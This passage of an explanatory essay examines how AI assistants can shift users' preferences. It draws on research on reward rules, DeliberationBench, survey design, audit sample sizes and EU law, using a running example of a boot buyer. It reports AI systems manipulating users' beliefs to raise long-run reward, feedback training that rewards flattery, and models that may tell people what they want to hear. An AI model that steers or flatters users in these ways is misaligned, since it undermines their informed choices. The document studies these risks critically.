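Carroll and colleagues show the danger with the example of Bob, who at first hates conspiracy theories and scores being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, it breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in simple cases where a change of mind can't be reversed, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if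 it raises the person's average score in the long run. Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem, because some tricks, such as clickbait, raise scores at once but reduce trust later.

The paper compares eight rules for deciding whose scores count. For example, suppose the buyer arrives wanting light, unlined boots. She would score each walk in them 7 out of 10 and each walk in waterproof boots 3. The assistant can leave her preferences as they are or persuade her to prefer waterproof boots, after which she would score each walk in those 9 and each walk in light boots 2. Either way, she gets the boots she then wants and takes ten walks in them.

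| Rule | Whose scores count | Should the assistant persuade her? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Hers during each walk | Yes, 90 beats 70 |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to everything | Yes, 90 beats 70 |
| Initial reward | Hers on arrival | No, 30 is less than 70 |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | No, 30 is less than 70 |
| Constrained real-time | Hers during each walk, with no influence allowed | No, the rule forbids it |
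| Myopic reward | Hers at the next step only | Only if she enjoys the sales pitch |
| Privileged reward | Those of a self that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the choice of self |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become, each with a veto | No, her arriving self would lose 40 points |

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it. By then the reply may have flattered them or hidden something from them.

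Rules that forbid influence can also block useful advice. Suppose a second buyer wants waterproof boots for a week in the desert, and the assistant explains that her feet will be soaked in sweat. If we swap the names of the boots, the numbers are the same as for the first buyer, so every rule that blocked the sales pitch also blocks this explanation. The numbers alone can't show whether the change was good for her. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story they can retell so that the influence seems welcome without altering the mathematics.

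Optimizing for a user's initial preferences doesn't reliably prevent influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that optimized for his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy.

The most interesting of the eight is ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which Carroll and colleagues devised. It permits a course of action only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the permitted courses, the system picks one that can't be made better for one self without making it worse for another. This gives a sensible result for the boot buyer. The assistant may find her a better width if that would make every walk more pleasant whichever boots she prefers, but it may not use a badge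 to change her mind about linings.

The rule also gives a person's mistaken selves a veto. The buyer going to the desert can block the explanation that would have protected her feet, because she hasn't heard it yet. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings the rule may permit only doing nothing, and Kanwal and Tran criticise it for the same reason. It is also unclear what doing nothing means when someone has just asked an assistant for boots. The assistant could stay silent or give her an unfiltered list of every boot in the shop, but the list would influence her too.

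Another approach considers why the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on AI systems that learn from people's moral judgments, distinguishes "legitimate" changes from others. A change that comes from thinking over all the information should count, while a system should treat random variation as noise. On this view, the assistant should follow the buyer's new preference if she changed her mind after reading about linings, but not if she changed it because of the badge. This test is close to asking again with full information, and it is just as hard to run on a single user.

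### Comparing an assistant with a citizens' panel

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests whether an AI system changes people's views in the same direction as a process that many already consider fair. This avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later selves. The process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they poll the same people again.

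Hewitt and colleagues used results from four American polls between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbot behaviour. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online to rate some of these proposals before and after chatting with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

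Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0-to-10 scale for the political questions and 1.30 for the questions about chatbots. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance for either set of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), and it did not appear in the travel group. The six models had similar effects, although people rated some as much more enjoyable and accurate than others.

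The AI conversations only partly resembled the deliberative polls. Opinions moved closer together in the polls (their standard deviation fell by 0.13 points) but spread further apart after the AI conversations (it rose by 0.10 to 0.11), though that rise didn't clearly differ from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but didn't shrink after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which strangers in a discussion group are less likely to do.

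To apply the standard to boots, someone would have to gather a panel of hikers, brief them on linings, let them question bootmakers and foot specialists, and record how their preferences changed. If the panel moved away from waterproof boots while the assistant's customers moved towards them, the assistant would need to account for the difference.

This comparison works less well for boots than for public policy, because the best boots differ from one hiker to the next. Suppose 50 of 100 hikers walk on wet ground and 50 on dry, and after the panel each wants the boots that suit her. An assistant might also leave 50 people wanting waterproof boots, but 25 of them might walk in the desert, while 25 hikers on wet ground want unlined boots. The averages would match even though half the hikers want the wrong boots. Comparing the two groups separately would reveal this, and Hewitt and colleagues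 checked their results by party and starting opinion, but researchers need to know which groups matter.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark would also penalize an AI system that informed people better than a panel does. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time and advise against training models to match the polls. Panel results also go out of date, and nobody is likely to convene a new panel for every product.

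### A building code for questions

None of these standards tells a designer how to ask a better question. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) offers older advice on that. It takes up the comparison of a questioner with an architect and argues that questioners, like architects, need a building code. Its code lists faults that can occur while someone constructs a preference, with guidelines for reducing each one. One fault is taking too narrow a view, such as valuing something without considering what else the money could buy.

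An experiment that Payne and Schkade published with two colleagues in 2000 shows how hard that fault is to remove. They asked people in Texas and North Carolina what they would pay for five environmental programmes, including preventing oil spills and reintroducing the red wolf. Although everyone knew from the start that there would be five, people offered much more for a programme when it came first than when it came later. The first programme also affected the total, because people offered more for the other programmes when they began with oil spills, which they valued most, than when they began with wolves, which they valued least.

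Reminding people of the alternatives therefore wasn't enough. People seem to have taken the alternatives seriously only after pricing one. An assistant that asks a buyer for her boot budget before she has thought about the rest of her kit will probably get a higher figure than one that asks afterwards.

Payne and colleagues also say that the code should depend on whether the questions are for design or prediction. A shop that wants to forecast sales should ask buyers under the conditions they will face in the shop, including badges, because the resulting distortions will also affect sales. An assistant helping someone decide should remove as many distortions as it can. Companies may mistake a question that predicts purchases well for one that helps people decide. Sellers can also misuse the code's list of faults to learn how to produce them.

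There is little evidence that following such a code improves people's preferences. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* tried to apply it through a procedure that encourages slower, more deliberate thinking. The procedure was meant to reduce the prominence effect, in which people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they state trade-offs. The resulting judgments appeared free of the effect, but only two people took part, both managers of oyster habitats.

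The individual remedies have rather more support.

**An assistant should ask an open question before showing options.** Schuman and Presser's job survey and the experiments with writing assistants both support this, because people who saw ready-made answers or suggestions first tended to stick to them. But an open question is little help to a beginner who doesn't know that hiking boots come in different widths. The assistant could ask what matters to her, then show a list of other things hikers consider and ask whether any of them changes her answer. Nobody seems to have tested this sequence in an assistant.

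**Rotating the order** is well established in survey research. It cancels order effects in the totals, but each buyer still sees only one order, so it improves the company's records more than it helps the buyer.

**Asking in two formats.** The assistant could ask the buyer to choose between a light pair at $120 and a waterproof pair at $150, and separately ask how much extra she would pay for a waterproof lining. If she picks the waterproof pair but says she would pay only $10 for the lining, her answers conflict. Research on preference reversals suggests that such conflicts will be common. Most systems would average the answers or keep the latest, but telling her about the conflict and asking what she thinks would be more useful, because she may not have made up her mind. The assistant has to ask gently, because people may change an answer under pressure, as some of the men in Lichtenstein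 and Slovic's interviews may have done.

**Letting users correct the summary.** The choice blindness experiments suggest that users asked "Is this right?" will catch some mistakes and miss many. Because people tend to agree with statements, "What should I change?" is probably a better question. An assistant could also show the buyer's own words beside its version and mark what it added. She would then see that she clicked on "fully waterproof" and that "for wet mountain trails" came from the assistant. This seems sensible, but there is no published test of how many more errors people would catch.

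### Auditing one question

A company can test whether a question's wording matters by running the survey researcher's split-ballot experiment on its own users, without settling any of the philosophical disputes. For example, it could ask one group "How waterproof do the boots need to be?" and another "Do you need waterproof boots, or does it not matter?" Both groups see the same three answers, in random order and with no badge. The company then compares how many people in each group click on "fully waterproof".

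The number of users it needs depends on the size of the shift it wants to detect. A common formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of users per wording, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who click on the answer in each group. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in twenty when the wordings make no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size. To detect a shift from 50% to 60%:

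n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 384

A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 388 users per wording, so about 390 is enough, or 780 in all. A large assistant probably gets that many boot buyers in a day. Outside researchers would have to recruit them, which they could afford for one question but not for thousands.

Detecting a smaller shift, from 50% to 55%, takes about 1,560 users per wording. A company that audits 20 questions should also expect about one false alarm, even if none of the questions has any effect. If it tightens the significance threshold to account for this, it needs about 730 users per wording to detect the original ten-point shift.

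An audit needs to check the recommendations as well as the answers, because the buyer receives a list of boots. Suppose the assistant ranks a waterproof pair first for 90% of people who click "fully waterproof" and for 30% of everyone else. If the wording raises the share of people who click that answer from 50% to 60%, the share shown a waterproof pair first rises from 60% to 66%. Detecting that six-point difference takes about 1,000 users per wording, so an audit only large enough to detect the change in answers would probably miss the change in recommendations.

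The two measures can also give different results. An assistant may rank waterproof boots first for everybody, in which case the wording of the question changes only its records, and the fault lies in the ranking. Or the answers may match while the recommendations differ, because the assistant's summary includes words from the question as well as from the reply.

A gap between the two groups' answers shows that at least one wording influences people, but not which one gets answers closer to what they want. To find out, the company would have to ask both groups again later, when they have full information, and start with more people because many won't return. It should also include a group that gets no question, since being asked at all can make people check less.

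### What the law reaches

A company that ran this audit and found a ten-point shift would rarely have a legal duty to do anything about it.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion also leads someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

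The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, are not binding, but they are the best indication of how regulators will interpret it. They recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone intending it. This matters here because questions can also steer users' preferences unintentionally. The guidelines leave ordinary lawful persuasion outside the ban.

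The boot question meets almost none of the ban's conditions. The badge is visible, so it isn't subliminal. It might impair the buyer's decision a little, but hardly appreciably. Above all, sweaty feet and a wasted $30 are not significant harm. The ban could cover an assistant that used the same techniques to steer someone in debt towards a ruinous loan, or a sick person away from treatment. The Act's preamble mentions harms that build up over time, which leaves some room to argue that the ban covers many small nudges to the same person, but it's much harder to argue that it covers a tiny loss to each of ten million buyers.

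Article 25 of the Digital Services Act addresses the design of questions more directly. It forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions, and it does not require significant harm. The Commission may issue guidance on specific practices, including giving some choices more prominence than others when asking for a decision, a description that fits a "recommended" badge.

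Article 25 applies only to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information for their users and spread it to the public, such as social networks and online marketplaces. A private conversation with an assistant doesn't obviously qualify. A search engine doesn't either, so classifying ChatGPT's search feature as one would not bring it under Article 25. An assistant built into a marketplace is more likely to be covered, but Article 25 doesn't apply to practices covered by the EU's older law on unfair commercial practices, which usually applies when a business sells to a consumer.

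That older law may be the most useful one for the boot buyer. It covers misleading claims and omissions that lead the average consumer to a purchase she would not otherwise have made, and it requires sellers to disclose when a company has paid for a higher place in search results. It could apply to an undisclosed payment for putting a waterproof pair at the top. It would be harder to apply to a payment for asking about rain, because the buyer sees no paid result. Disclosure alone may not protect her much, since the sponsor labels had little effect in the e-book experiment.

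In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act. One breach, under Article 25, concerned the blue tick, which had once meant that X had verified a user's identity but was now for sale. No regulator seems to have published a decision under either article about the questions an AI assistant asks.

The developers' own rules go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a rule headed "Don't have an agenda" that bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own aims. Steering includes emphasizing facts selectively and hiding relevant ones. Businesses that build on the models may limit what the assistant discusses, but they may not have it undermine a user's ability to make decisions based on accurate information. On a strict reading, these rules cover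 an assistant that praises linings for keeping rain out and hides their effect on sweat. They don't clearly cover a leading question that the model asks out of habit, because it has no agenda behind it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids influence that exploits people's psychological weaknesses or bypasses their reasoning. It treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing to the person as a warning sign. This is a good test for a paid question, since an assistant could hardly expect a user to be pleased to hear, "I'm asking about rain because a lining company pays for it." It is a poor test for the original badge, because the assistant could comfortably explain that it recommends waterproof boots because most people ask for them, and hearing this might make the user more inclined to choose them.

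Nobody outside the companies enforces these documents, except where a regulator can argue that breaking a published promise misled customers. Neither company seems to have published measurements of how its assistant's questions change what users say they want.
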